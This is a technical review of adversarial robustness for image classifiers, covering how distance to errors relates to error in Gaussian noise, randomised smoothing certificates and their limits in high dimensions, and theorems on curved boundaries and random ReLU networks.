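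| Picture | Clean error rate | ℓ2 distance to the nearest error | ℓ∞ distance | Noise error rate at σ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 pixels | 1.3% | 1.12 | 0.04 | 0.26% |
| 78,400: each pixel copied into a 10 by 10 block | 1.3% | 11.2 | 0.04 | almost 0 |
| 78,400: independent pixels, class averages still 0.04 from grey | almost 0 | 11.2 | 0.04 | almost 0 |
| 78,400: independent pixels, class averages only 0.004 from grey | 1.3% | 1.12 | 0.004 | 0.26% |

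In the two middle rows, the separation between the classes grows with n, as Tanay and Griffin assume, and the change needed per pixel stays at 0.04. In the last row, the separation in ℓ2 stays fixed while n grows. Each pixel is now much less informative about the class, and the classifier keeps its accuracy by combining a hundred times as many pixels. An attacker can then erase the difference between the classes by changing every pixel by 0.004. Goodfellow and colleagues' argument holds in this row, but it depends on the additional assumption that each pixel becomes less informative as n grows.

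The half-space formula is correct in all four rows. Once μ is measured, it gives the ℓ2 distance regardless of how the image came to have so many pixels, but it doesn't predict how μ changes with n.

Recent theory tends to assume that the separation between classes grows with dimension. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) studies two Gaussian classes under attacks of ℓ2 length up to ε√n. It requires ε√n to be smaller than the distance from the origin to the class average, since otherwise the attacker could completely cancel the difference between the classes. For the pictures in the table, ε must therefore stay below 0.04 in the first three rows and below 0.004 in the last.

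### A linear classifier with no nearby errors, and one with too many

Tanay and Griffin also describe a high-dimensional linear problem without adversarial examples. The images are 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. A support vector machine learns to ignore the left half and add up the pixels in the right half. An attacker has to turn the right half grey to reach the decision boundary, and the image then looks halfway between the classes to people too. The nearest error is about 35 away in ℓ2, and Gaussian noise at σ = 0.4 practically never causes a mistake.

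A classifier can also be much more fragile than its task requires, through a mechanism Tanay and Griffin call boundary tilting. If the data hardly vary in some direction, the classifier can put a large weight on that direction without affecting its accuracy on clean inputs. But the large weight tilts the boundary close to the data.

For example, suppose that the two classes sit at +1 and −1 along one axis and that every clean input is 0 along a second axis. A classifier that uses only the first axis has its nearest error at distance 1. If the classifier also uses the second axis, with 10 times the weight of the first, clean accuracy is still 100%, but the nearest error is only 0.0995 away. At σ = 0.1, this change raises the error rate in noise from about 10⁻²³ to 16%.

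The tilt does not affect clean test error, because clean inputs do not vary along the second axis, but it does affect error in Gaussian noise, which moves inputs along every axis. In experiments on the 3s and 7s, Tanay and Griffin found that the amount of tilt depended on regularisation, a penalty on large weights during training. With a strong penalty, the classifier came close to one that compares an input with the average picture of each class. With a weak penalty, it overfitted the training data, and much smaller changes to an input could fool it.

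### The cost of robustness to most perturbations and to all of them

If nearly all perturbations are harmless to a linear model, requiring it to be robust to nearly all of them should barely reduce its performance. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) proves this for linear regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a label. The result also appears in Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024).

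The input x consists of n independent standard normal values. The target is θ₀·x plus random error, the model predicts θ·x, and the loss is the squared difference between the two. Perturbations are drawn uniformly from an ℓ2 ball of radius ε. Robustness to all of them is measured by the model's highest loss in the ball, and robustness to most of them by the highest loss left after excluding the worst share ρ, say 1%.

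Let r be the model's error on the unperturbed input. The worst perturbation points along θ and raises the loss from r² to (|r| + ε‖θ‖₂)², which has no n in it. A random perturbation shifts the prediction by an amount that is close to Gaussian, with standard deviation ε‖θ‖₂/√n. After the worst share ρ is set aside, the highest remaining loss is therefore about

r² + 2|r| · ε‖θ‖₂ · Φ⁻¹(1 − ρ)/√n

The extra term shrinks towards zero as n grows, so for any fixed ρ above zero, robustness to most perturbations raises the loss above the best possible loss on clean inputs by an amount of order 1/√n. At ρ = 0 the increase stays constant as n grows, a gap that Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani had already found in 2020.

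Suppose θ₀ has length 1, the random error has variance 1, and ε = 0.5. The best clean loss is then 1. With n = 3,072 and ρ = 1%, the robust loss is about 1.03. If the model has to withstand every perturbation, its lowest possible loss is about 1.76, which it reaches by shrinking its weights to roughly half their proper size. This loss is the same for every n.

Robey gives a matching result for two Gaussian classes. To be right on a share 1 − ρ of the perturbations, a linear classifier needs its boundary to be only εΦ⁻¹(1 − ρ)/√n from the input. This is the half-space formula, −σΦ⁻¹(μ), with ε/√n in place of σ and ρ in place of μ. For ε = 0.5, n = 3,072 and ρ = 1%, the required distance is 0.021, compared with 0.5 for robustness to every perturbation.

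When ε is fixed in ℓ2, the required distance falls toward zero as n grows. If ε instead grows with √n, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues recommend for images, ε/√n stays constant and the required distance no longer falls.

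## What does error in Gaussian noise prove about any classifier?

When the decision boundary isn't flat, the half-space formula doesn't hold, and the noise error rate μ no longer determines how far the clean picture is from its nearest error. But μ still limits how far a typical noisy copy can be from an error, and the limit is the same expression, −σΦ⁻¹(μ). This limit applies to every classifier because it follows from a fact about Gaussian distributions, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Ford and colleagues take from a 1975 paper by Borell.

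### Why half-spaces expand least

The oldest isoperimetric problem is to enclose a field of fixed area with as little fence as possible, and the answer is a circle. Of all fields with that area, a circle also grows least when you add everything within a short distance ε of it, because the area gained is roughly ε times the length of the fence.

The Gaussian version measures a set by its probability instead of its area. Take all the error sets that catch a share μ of the noisy copies, and expand each by ε in every direction. The half-space gains the least probability. In symbols, for a noisy copy x = x₀ + σz,

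P(d(x, E) ≤ ε) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ)

The right-hand side is the exact value for a half-space whose boundary is −σΦ⁻¹(μ) from the clean picture. The expansion moves that boundary ε closer.

A one-dimensional example shows why splitting an error set makes it expand faster. Suppose E contains 1% of the area under a bell curve. If all of it is in one tail, E begins 2.33 standard deviations from the centre. If half is in each tail, both parts begin at 2.58. The curve is lower there, but E now grows at two edges. Expanding E by one standard deviation raises its share of the area to 9.2% with one tail and 11.5% with two. The theorem extends this comparison to every shape, in any number of dimensions.

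For σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, the inequality gives these minimum shares:

| Distance ε | Smallest possible share of noisy copies with an error within ε |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 9% |
| 0.2 | 37% |
| 0.23 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 75% |
| 0.4 | 95% |

Ford and colleagues use the distance at which the share reaches one half. This is m, the median distance from a noisy copy to its nearest error. Suppose μ is below one half, since otherwise m is zero.

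1. Half of the noisy copies have an error within m, so setting ε = m makes the left-hand side one half.
2. The inequality then becomes Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + m/σ) ≤ 1/2.
3. Φ is increasing and Φ(0) = 1/2, so Φ⁻¹(μ) + m/σ ≤ 0.
4. Rearranging gives m ≤ −σΦ⁻¹(μ), with equality when E is a half-space.

Applying the bound requires only an error count. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with added noise and measured its error rate on noisy copies of each test picture at σ = 0.1. For about 40% of the pictures, the rate was at least one in a thousand. At least half of the noisy copies of each of those pictures must lie within a distance of 0.31 from an error, although the copies are about 5.54 from the clean picture.

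A classifier needs an extremely low error rate in noise if its errors are to lie far from noisy copies of an image. Ford and colleagues calculate that even in very strong noise (σ = 0.6), the rate must fall below 10⁻¹⁵ before the bound allows a distance above 5. (A rate of 10⁻¹⁵ allows about 4.8, and reaching 5 requires about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷.) Their ImageNet network, trained on noise of this strength, mislabelled 40% of the noisy test photographs. A change of length 5 is still small for a large photograph. When they searched for changes up to that length that would lower a photograph's SSIM similarity score as much as possible, the altered photographs looked almost identical to the originals.

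### The clean picture can be much farther from an error

The inequality applies to noisy copies, and hardly any of them land near the clean picture, even though it is the centre of the noise. The inequality therefore puts no useful limit on the clean picture's distance to an error. The table shows three error sets for a CIFAR-10 picture at σ = 0.1, each containing exactly 1% of the noisy copies.

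| Error set | Distance from the clean picture | Median distance from a noisy copy |
|---|---|---|
| Everything beyond one flat boundary | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Everything beyond either of two parallel boundaries, on opposite sides of the picture | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Everything more than 5.71 from the picture | 5.71 | 0.17 |

The last row is the earlier example, in which errors surround the picture at a distance. There, an attacker starting from the clean picture has to move about 25 times as far as the half-space formula predicts.

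If any classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies of a picture wrong (μ = 1%), its nearest error is at most 5.71 from the clean picture, because only 1% of the noise is longer than 5.71. The nearest error can also be arbitrarily close, since a region of errors too thin to affect μ can extend that close to the clean picture. A narrower range requires some assumption about the shape of the boundary.

### Turning accuracy in noise into a guarantee

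Accuracy in noise can also prove that errors are absent, if one is willing to change the classifier. The method is randomised smoothing. Lecuyer and colleagues proved the first guarantee for it and Li and colleagues a stronger one. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then found the best possible guarantee for Gaussian noise. It works like this:

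1. Choose a noise level σ and make many noisy copies of the input x.
2. Run an ordinary classifier, called the base classifier, on every copy.
3. Return the label with the most votes.
4. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label. If p is above one half, no change to x of ℓ2 length less than σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the winner.

Suppose an attacker shifts x by δ before the noise is added. The noisy copies now centre on x + δ, and the winning label may lose votes. The proof uses only p to describe the base classifier, so it has to allow for the classifier with that p that loses the most votes. This worst-case classifier gives the winning label to the points that are most likely under the old noise relative to the new. For two Gaussians of the same width, those points form a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to δ.

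The worst case is therefore a linear classifier, whose boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p) from x by the half-space formula. After a shift of length ‖δ‖ directly towards the boundary, the winning label's share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ). It stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.1 and p = 0.99, the safe radius is 0.23, the same number as before because Φ⁻¹(0.99) = −Φ⁻¹(0.01). The half-space is the extreme case in both theorems. It keeps noisy copies as far as possible from errors, but it also makes the vote as easy as possible to overturn. Cohen and colleagues prove that p alone can't guarantee a larger radius, because for any longer shift the vote changes for some base classifier with the same p. If the base classifier is linear, voting doesn't change its answers, and the safe radius is the true distance to its boundary.

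Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label, then 100,000 more to find a lower limit on p that holds with 99.9% confidence. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph on one graphics card. The sample size also limits the radius they can certify to 3.8σ, because the lower limit on p is only 0.99993 even if all 100,000 copies get the same label.

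Computing only the label is much faster. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds, but the vote was too close to give an answer for 12% of photographs. That share fell to 1% with 10,000 copies. An attacker can exploit this by moving a picture almost to the edge of its safe radius, where votes are much more often too close to give an answer.

Raising σ increases the radius for a given p but makes the copies harder to classify. At σ = 0.25, the vote was right on 67% of clean ImageNet photographs, and right with a safe radius of at least 0.5 on 49%. At σ = 1, it was right on 44%, and right with a safe radius of at least 3 on 12%.

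### Why the guarantee belongs to the vote

Ford and colleagues use a network's accuracy in noise to judge the robustness of the same network. Cohen and colleagues contrast such work with their own method, randomised smoothing, in which accuracy in noise makes a new classifier robust but the network inside it may remain fragile.

A base classifier could give the wrong label to every point within distance 1 of a CIFAR-10 picture, including the picture itself, and still label 99% of noisy copies correctly at σ = 0.1. Practically none of the copies land within distance 1 of the picture, so those errors have almost no effect on the vote. The vote is right and has a safe radius of 0.23, even though the base classifier is wrong everywhere within that radius.

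The isoperimetric inequality also applies to the base classifier. If it mislabels 1% of the noisy copies, at least half of the copies are within 0.23 of one of its errors. This doesn't threaten the vote, because the attacker has to choose a single shift before the system draws the noise, and that shift moves every copy. The attack succeeds only if the shift carries enough copies across the boundary to change the winner.

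A system that runs the base network once on the incoming picture therefore has no guarantee, however accurate the network is in noise. The base network also needs training on noise for the vote to work well, because noisy copies at moderate σ look unlike anything in an ordinary network's training data.

### How the guarantee shrinks in other norms

The safe radius σΦ⁻¹(p) does not contain n, but it is an ℓ2 radius. A change that moves every value by ε has ℓ2 length ε√n, so an ℓ2 radius of R only guarantees safety up to an ℓ∞ limit of R/√n. For σ = 0.1 and p = 0.99, that limit is 0.0042 for a CIFAR-10 picture, or about one step on the 0–255 scale, and 0.0006 for a 224 by 224 photograph, or 0.15 of a step. Reaching the usual limit of 8/255 with 99% of the votes would require a σ of 0.75 for the CIFAR-10 picture and 5.2 for the photograph, although pixel values only run from 0 to 1.

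For a general norm with p̂ of at least 2 (the hat distinguishes it from the vote share p), the divisor is n^(1/2 − 1/p̂). Three papers from 2020 show that using another kind of noise can't avoid this loss in general.

In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) considered noise drawn independently for each value from the same symmetric distribution. Their proof uses a base classifier that adds up all the values. The noise changes this sum by about σ√n, while an attacker who moves every value by ε changes it by εn, so an ε of order σ/√n is enough to overturn the vote, whatever the shape of the noise. In the CIFAR-10 example, their bound limits the ℓ∞ radius to 0.013, about three times what Gaussian noise already certifies.

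Noise drawn uniformly from a cube does much worse than Gaussian noise against ℓ∞ attacks, even though the set of allowed attacks is also a cube. At the same σ, Kumar and colleagues' bound for it is about 0.0001, because shifting a cube slightly along every axis quickly reduces its overlap with the original. They also trained networks on noise of several shapes and found that, at a fixed σ, the shape barely changed the share of correct votes.

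Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, dropped the requirement that the noise be independent. If shifting the picture noticeably changes the distribution of its noisy copies, the vote of some base classifier can change. The noise must therefore be wide in every direction an attacker can use, and an ℓ∞ limit of ε allows shifts of length ε√n along at least n/2 perpendicular directions. The variance of the noise must grow in proportion to n for at least 99% of the input values.

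The constants in this proof are loose. For a limit of 8/255 and a vote of 75% to 25%, the proof shows that the average noise level must be at least 0.09 on CIFAR-10 pictures and 0.61 on the photographs, whereas Gaussian noise would need levels of 2.6 and 18. But both requirements grow by the same factor of 7 from CIFAR-10 to the photographs, and Blum and colleagues conclude that certifying an ℓ2 radius and dividing by √n is almost the best that smoothing can do.

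*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) gives the most general result, which covers every method that uses only the vote share, even if the noise differs from one input to another. The result requires that any two inputs at least 1 apart in the chosen norm remain distinguishable after the noise is added. For vote shares not too far above one half, the safe radius in the ℓp̂ norm is then at most a constant times n^(1/p̂ − 1/2) when p̂ is above 2. For ℓ1 and ℓ2 it is at most a constant, so it can't grow with n. Gaussian noise achieves these rates in every norm.

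Better noise can still improve the constant. Yang and colleagues show that the best noise for ℓ1 attacks has the shape of a cube. They used it to certify 25% of ImageNet photographs at an ℓ1 radius of 4, up from 14% with the previous method.

A separate claim, that even the ℓ2 radius shrinks with n, holds only if the total length of the noise stays fixed as n grows. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) quotes a 2021 bound by Wu and colleagues for any continuous noise that is equally likely to point in opposite directions. Under this bound, the ℓ2 radius is less than 5/√n times the distance within which a fraction of about p of the noise falls. For Gaussian noise, that distance is about σ√n, so the √n cancels and the bound is about 5σ in any dimension.

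### Can larger pictures take more noise?

All of these limits on the radius are relative to the noise level, so a picture that tolerates more noise can have a larger radius. Cohen and colleagues point out that high-resolution pictures often tolerate more noise. Averaging each 4 by 4 block of a 224 by 224 photograph gives a 56 by 56 picture with a quarter of the noise per value. If a classifier can classify the small picture at σ = 0.25, it can classify the large one at σ = 1 by averaging first. The ℓ2 radius then grows with √n, and the ℓ∞ radius stays the same.

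Yang and colleagues' theorem rules this out by requiring that distant inputs remain distinguishable. They call that requirement very mild, but two pictures that differ in a single pixel can be 1 apart in ℓ∞. Noise that grows with √n hides such a difference and can still leave the subject of the picture clear, and few real classes depend on one pixel.

Extra pixels can keep the safe radii from shrinking if they improve accuracy in noise enough. Kumar and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 at 8 by 8, 16 by 16 and 32 by 32 pixels, with a separate network for each size. At σ = 0.12, accuracy in noise rose enough with resolution that the safe radii grew even in ℓp norms with p > 2. But when they compared CIFAR-10 with ImageNet at σ = 0.25, the ℓ2 radius was not substantially larger on ImageNet, so the radii in higher norms fell almost as fast as the formula predicts, which is a factor of 7 for ℓ∞. ImageNet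 has 1,000 classes, and telling them apart requires much of the additional detail. This comparison changes the task as well as n, so it can't isolate the effect of dimension, but it is closer to how people use large images.

### What has improved since 2020

Most of the progress has come from better base classifiers and less computation. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues put a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, in front of an ordinary classifier. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses this design and lets the noise level σ vary from image to image. One smoothed network chooses σ for the input by a vote, and a second vote at that σ chooses the label. The choice of σ can't change within a certain radius of the input, and the final guarantee is the smaller of that radius and the second vote's radius.

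The table gives the percentage of ImageNet photographs that each method labels correctly with at least the stated ℓ2 radius. Multiscale is an earlier method that also adapts the noise to the input.

| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, best σ for each radius | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 |
| Diffusion model, σ = 0.5 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| Diffusion model, σ = 1 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
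| Multiscale | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| Sun and colleagues | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

Sun and colleagues beat Multiscale at the first three radii, but a fixed σ of 0.5 does better still at all three. That fixed σ can't certify a radius above 1.6, because they used 10,000 copies per picture and a unanimous vote of that size certifies only 3.2σ. Choosing σ per picture gives one system that works at both small and large radii, but it raises the average time to certify a picture from 14.1 to 22.6 seconds.

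Two papers from 2026 reduce the computation much further. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026), in *RRISE*, estimate that Cohen and colleagues' procedure would take over 1,500 GPU-hours for 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They train a second network, a surrogate, to predict the vote shares from the clean picture, then correct its predictions using a set of pictures for which they have counted the votes. One pass through the surrogate replaces up to 10,000 passes through the base network, and certified accuracy stays within 0.84 percentage points of the full vote. After about 100,000 pictures, the surrogate has saved as much computation as its training required.

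The guarantee still covers only the vote, not the surrogate's own answer to an attacked picture. When the surrogate outputs a positive radius, then with high probability it has correctly predicted the vote's winner and the vote is constant within that radius.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, accept a weaker guarantee. On average, at most 5% of future pictures will both pass their test and have a prediction that an attack has changed. No individual picture gets a guarantee. At a radius of 0.14 on ImageNet, the certification step needs one pass instead of 1,950, but it certifies 56.11% of the pictures instead of 70.06%. Choosing the label still takes 50 passes, so the total falls from 2,000 passes to 51. If the system runs the full procedure whenever the quick test fails, it certifies 72.35% of the pictures with an average of 829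 passes.

None of these advances removes the factor of √n from ℓ∞ guarantees. Sun et al. and Park et al. still certify an ℓ2 radius of σΦ⁻¹(p), and the ImageNet test in Zargarbashi et al. also uses Gaussian noise and an ℓ2 radius. The 2020 limits still apply to methods that use only the vote shares.

Yang and colleagues suggested that one way to get past them is to use more information about the base classifier. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) does this by assuming a limit on how fast the network's outputs can change with its input, and combining that limit with the vote shares to derive a larger safe radius. Computing the exact limit for a neural network is NP-hard, and estimates that take little compute can be very loose.

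*Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reduces the dimension instead. It projects each picture onto a lower-dimensional space before adding noise, which removes the directions in which the data hardly vary. Classifiers with Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundaries can be attacked along those directions, but an attacker gains nothing by changing a picture along them once the projection has removed them.

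## What can be proved for classifiers with curved boundaries and for neural networks?

The isoperimetric inequality holds for error sets of any shape, so it puts almost no limit on how far the clean picture is from an error. The error sets of trained classifiers are less varied. If the boundary near a picture curves only slightly, or if the network's output is nearly linear there, the half-space formula should still be roughly right. Most of the theorems below make one of these two ideas precise.

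### How much can the boundary bend?

In the 2016 paper that also covers linear classifiers, Fawzi and colleagues use balls to measure the boundary's curvature. At each point of the boundary, they take the largest ball on each side that touches the boundary there without crossing it, and keep the smaller of the two radii. The curvature is 1/R, where R is the smallest such radius anywhere on the boundary. A flat boundary has zero curvature.

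For an attacker limited to k random directions, the shortest successful attack is still about √(n/k) times the distance d to the nearest error, up to constant factors, if the boundary between two classes satisfies

R ≥ 5ζ · (n/k) · d

The correction ζ is close to 1 when k is in the hundreds but huge when k is 1. For a CIFAR-10 picture that is 0.23 from its nearest error, and a guarantee that holds with 80% probability, the smallest allowed R is 5.3 if the attacker can use a quarter of all directions. It rises to about 280 with 31 directions and nearly four million with a single random direction. No two CIFAR-10 pictures are more than 55 apart, so for small k the theorem only covers boundaries that are practically flat across the whole space.

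Some of this strictness comes from loose constants, but noise really is sensitive to slight bending. Noise moves a picture mostly sideways, parallel to the boundary, by about σ√n. Over that distance, a sphere of radius R departs from a flat surface by about σ²n/(2R). If the errors fill the inside of the sphere, the boundary bends away from the picture, and the noise has to travel that much farther to reach it. If the errors are outside the sphere, the boundary bends around the picture and the noise has less far to go:

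μ ≈ Φ(−(d ± σ²n/(2R))/σ)

The table applies this to a CIFAR-10 picture at σ = 0.1. The nearest error is 0.23 away in every row.

| Where the errors are | Noise error rate | Distance given by the half-space formula |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a ball of radius 100 | 0.006% | 0.39 |
| Inside a ball of radius 1,000 | 0.65% | 0.25 |
| Beyond a flat boundary | 1% | 0.23 |
| Outside a ball of radius 1,000 | 1.5% | 0.22 |
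| Outside a ball of radius 100 | 21% | 0.08 |

Curvature can make the formula wrong in either direction, even when the bend is far too slight to see in a small neighbourhood. The effect grows with n, because the noise gets longer. If the formula still holds, it is because the bends cancel. A boundary can bend towards the picture along some directions and away from it along others, and only the total over all directions matters for noise. R measures only the sharpest bend anywhere, so the theorem's condition is much stricter than it needs to be for noise.

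Fawzi and colleagues tested the √(n/k) relation on four trained networks: two small LeNet networks, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10, and the larger VGG-F and VGG-19 for ImageNet. For 1,000 pictures per network, they searched for the shortest attack in random subspaces with between a hundredth and a quarter of all dimensions. The average length was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the flat-boundary estimate. At a hundredth of the dimensions, results for single pictures varied by 6 to 8% on ImageNet and by 19 to 34% on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The relation also held roughly for non-random directions. When they allowed only combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various sizes and positions, a mixture too faint to see still changed a photograph's label.

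This is good evidence that those networks' boundaries were close to flat, but it has limits. An attack with a hundredth of the dimensions is about ten times as long as d, whereas noise that causes 1% errors on CIFAR-10 is 24 times as long as d. The attack lengths also come from a search that may miss shorter attacks.

The theorem assumes a smooth boundary, which many current networks don't have. These networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, so their boundaries are flat pieces joined at creases. No ball fits into a crease from the narrow side, so the curvature there is infinite. The creases may be too slight to matter in practice, but that doesn't follow from the theorem.

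### Why the loss gets steeper as pictures get larger

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues leave the shape of the boundary aside and ask how steeply the loss rises at the picture. For a single neuron connected to every pixel, the argument goes like this:

1. As with a linear score, the worst change within a small ℓ∞ limit ε raises the loss by ε times the ℓ1 norm of its gradient, the sum of the absolute slopes.
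2. If a typical slope is g, that sum is about n·g. Larger pictures are therefore no easier to attack only if g shrinks like 1/n.
3. Before training, engineers normally draw a neuron's weights at random with a variance inversely proportional to its number of inputs. This keeps signals at the same scale from layer to layer. A neuron with n inputs then has weights of typical size 1/√n.
4. For this neuron the slopes are the weights, so g shrinks only like 1/√n, and the ℓ1 norm grows like n/√n = √n.

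Suppose the pixel values have a typical size of 1, so that the neuron's output does too. An attack that moves each value by 0.01 shifts the output by about 0.44 for a CIFAR-10 picture and by about 3.1 for a 224 by 224 photograph. Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted that the shift would grow in proportion to n, because they held the size of the weights fixed.

The ℓ2 norm of the gradient, by contrast, doesn't depend on n, so a larger picture doesn't help an attacker with a fixed ℓ2 limit. Nor does it increase the effect of random noise, which shifts the output by about σ times the ℓ2 norm. An attacker's effect on the output grows with n only if they may change every pixel by a fixed amount. At a fixed noise level, an untrained network could therefore become easier to attack in this way as n grows without making more errors in noise, as the half-space formula predicts for a linear classifier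 with weights of equal size.

The slope of a deep network's output with respect to one pixel is the sum of the contributions of all paths from that pixel to the output, where a path's contribution is the product of its weights. If the weights are random with mean zero, the cross terms between different paths in the squared slope cancel on average, and only the squared contributions remain. The standard random weights for ReLU networks have variance 2 divided by the neuron's number of inputs, and a ReLU blocks about half of the signals. Each neuron on a path therefore multiplies the path's average squared contribution by 1 divided by the neuron's number of inputs.

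That product is also the probability of following this path on a random walk that starts at the output and steps back to a randomly chosen input at each neuron. The walk must end at some pixel, so if all pixels are connected in the same way, it ends at any given one with probability 1/n. The average squared slope is then 1/n, regardless of the number of layers or their widths.

"Whatever the architecture" therefore means any plain stack of fully connected or convolutional layers with ReLUs and standard random weights. (A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image.) The theorem doesn't cover residual connections, which add a layer's unchanged input to its output, although Simon-Gabriel and colleagues expect the same principles to apply. The proof also assumes that the weights are independent of one another and of which ReLUs are active. Training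 makes the weights depend on the data and on each other, so for trained networks the result is a prediction that has to be tested.

### Does the growth survive training?

To test this, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained networks with the same number of parameters at each size. After ordinary training, the average ℓ1 norm of the gradient on test images still grew in proportion to √n. The networks were more vulnerable to PGD attacks with a fixed ℓ∞ limit when the images were larger, but their accuracy on clean images did not depend on image size.

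The images can't be the cause here, since a network that first averaged each block of copied pixels would be equally robust per pixel at every image size. Ordinary training did not produce such a network.

Adversarial training came much closer. Increasing its strength weakened the dependence on n and eventually removed it, though clean accuracy began to drop at about the same strength. For a given clean accuracy, the adversarially trained networks were about equally vulnerable at all four sizes, as if they had first shrunk the pictures back to 32 by 32.

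Copying pixels adds dimensions but no information, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues repeated the test on about 80,000 ImageNet photographs in 12 broad classes. They shrank the photographs from 256 by 256 pixels to smaller sizes. Vulnerability rose with n much as before, but adversarial training now gave a better balance of accuracy and robustness on the large photographs than on the shrunken ones, so real detail can help a defender.

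Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also compared gradients on training and test pictures. At first the two behaved alike, but after about 50 passes through the data, the gradients on the training pictures kept shrinking and stopped depending on n, while those on the test pictures grew and still scaled like √n. They suggest that away from its training pictures a network tends to return to the steep gradients it started with. Stopping training when the test loss was lowest gave a network that was more robust but a few points less accurate.

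Training doesn't always preserve the properties that theory predicts for an untrained network. Average pooling replaces each small block of values with its mean. Its weights are fixed and smaller than the standard random ones, so it reduces the gradients. In theory, if a network reduces the image size only by average pooling, the dependence on n should disappear. On CIFAR-10, networks with average pooling were more robust than the alternatives but less robust than predicted, because their gradients were about ten times larger after training than before.

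The attacks in the image-size experiments were also very small. The limit was 0.08% of the pixel range, a fifth of one step on the 0–255 scale. The usual limit of 8/255 is about 40 times larger. The gradient approximates the effect of tiny changes best, so these experiments are weaker evidence about attacks of the usual size.

### Networks with random weights

A steep gradient doesn't prove that an error is close, because the loss may level off before the label changes. A proof has to bound the network's behavior over a whole region around the picture. Several papers do this for untrained networks with random weights. These networks have no correct labels, so an adversarial example here is a nearby input that changes the sign of the output.

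Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that for most such networks and any fixed input x in n dimensions, a change of length about ‖x‖/√n, up to logarithmic factors, is enough to change the classification. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, that is 1.8% of the length of a CIFAR-10 picture and 0.26% of the length of a 224 by 224 photograph. The result doesn't depend on how the inputs are distributed, so it holds even for tasks that some other classifier could solve robustly.

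The clearest account of why this happens is by Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*. Scale the input so that its length is √n. With high probability, three things are then true:

- The output is of order 1.
- The gradient of the output has an ℓ2 length of order 1.
- The gradient hardly changes within any distance much smaller than √n.

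Moving the input a few units against the gradient therefore changes the output by a few units, which is enough to flip its sign. The gradient stays almost constant along the way, so a single step works. With ReLU activations, the same direction works for every input, though some inputs need it reversed.

In experiments with random inputs, Bubeck and colleagues flipped the sign of the output every time in networks with one hidden layer once n and the width both exceeded 50. The step size needed changed little as n and the width grew. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved similarly, but had to be larger before every attack succeeded.

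Later work mostly removed restrictions on the width of the layers:

- Daniely and Schacham required each layer to be much narrower than the one before. A layer that maps many values to few can still move its output in every direction after the ReLUs have switched off a large share of its inputs, so the gradient can't vanish.
- Bubeck and colleagues covered two-layer networks that are wider than the input, as long as the width isn't exponential in n.
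- Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, allowed any fixed number of layers, provided that no layer is exponentially wider than another.
- Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, dropped the condition on width. For two-layer networks they show that the change needed, as a share of ‖x‖, goes to zero as n and the width grow.

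Some limit on depth is necessary. Bartlett and colleagues also show that if the number of layers grows like a power of n, a random ReLU network can compute an almost constant function, with no sign change to find.

None of these proofs covers a network of practical size with useful constants. The proof by Bartlett and colleagues for networks with one hidden layer assumes that the input and the hidden layer each have at least (C log N)²⁴⁰ values, where N is the larger of the two sizes and C is a constant. Even with C = 1 and N = 3,072, this minimum is about 10²¹⁷. The experiments are a better guide to how networks of practical size behave.

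A more serious problem is that the theorems depend on the weights being random and independent of the input x. Random weights point in a random direction relative to x, so the output is only about 1/√n of what it would be if the two were aligned, and the input is close to the boundary by chance. Training is supposed to change this. In Tanay and Griffin's black-and-white example, the weights align with the difference between the classes, and the nearest error is 35 away. Even if a trained network stays nearly linear, which Bartlett and colleagues left open, its output need not be small.

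Daniely and Schacham also tried the attack on trained networks with 2 to 8 layers, which classified MNIST digits as even or odd. They scaled the images to a length of 28, and for most of 1,000 digits, a change of only a few units was enough to change the network's classification. The theory for random networks gives 1, up to constants and logarithms, so the order of magnitude is similar. But the test was narrow, because it covered only one easy task and networks with 100 neurons per layer.

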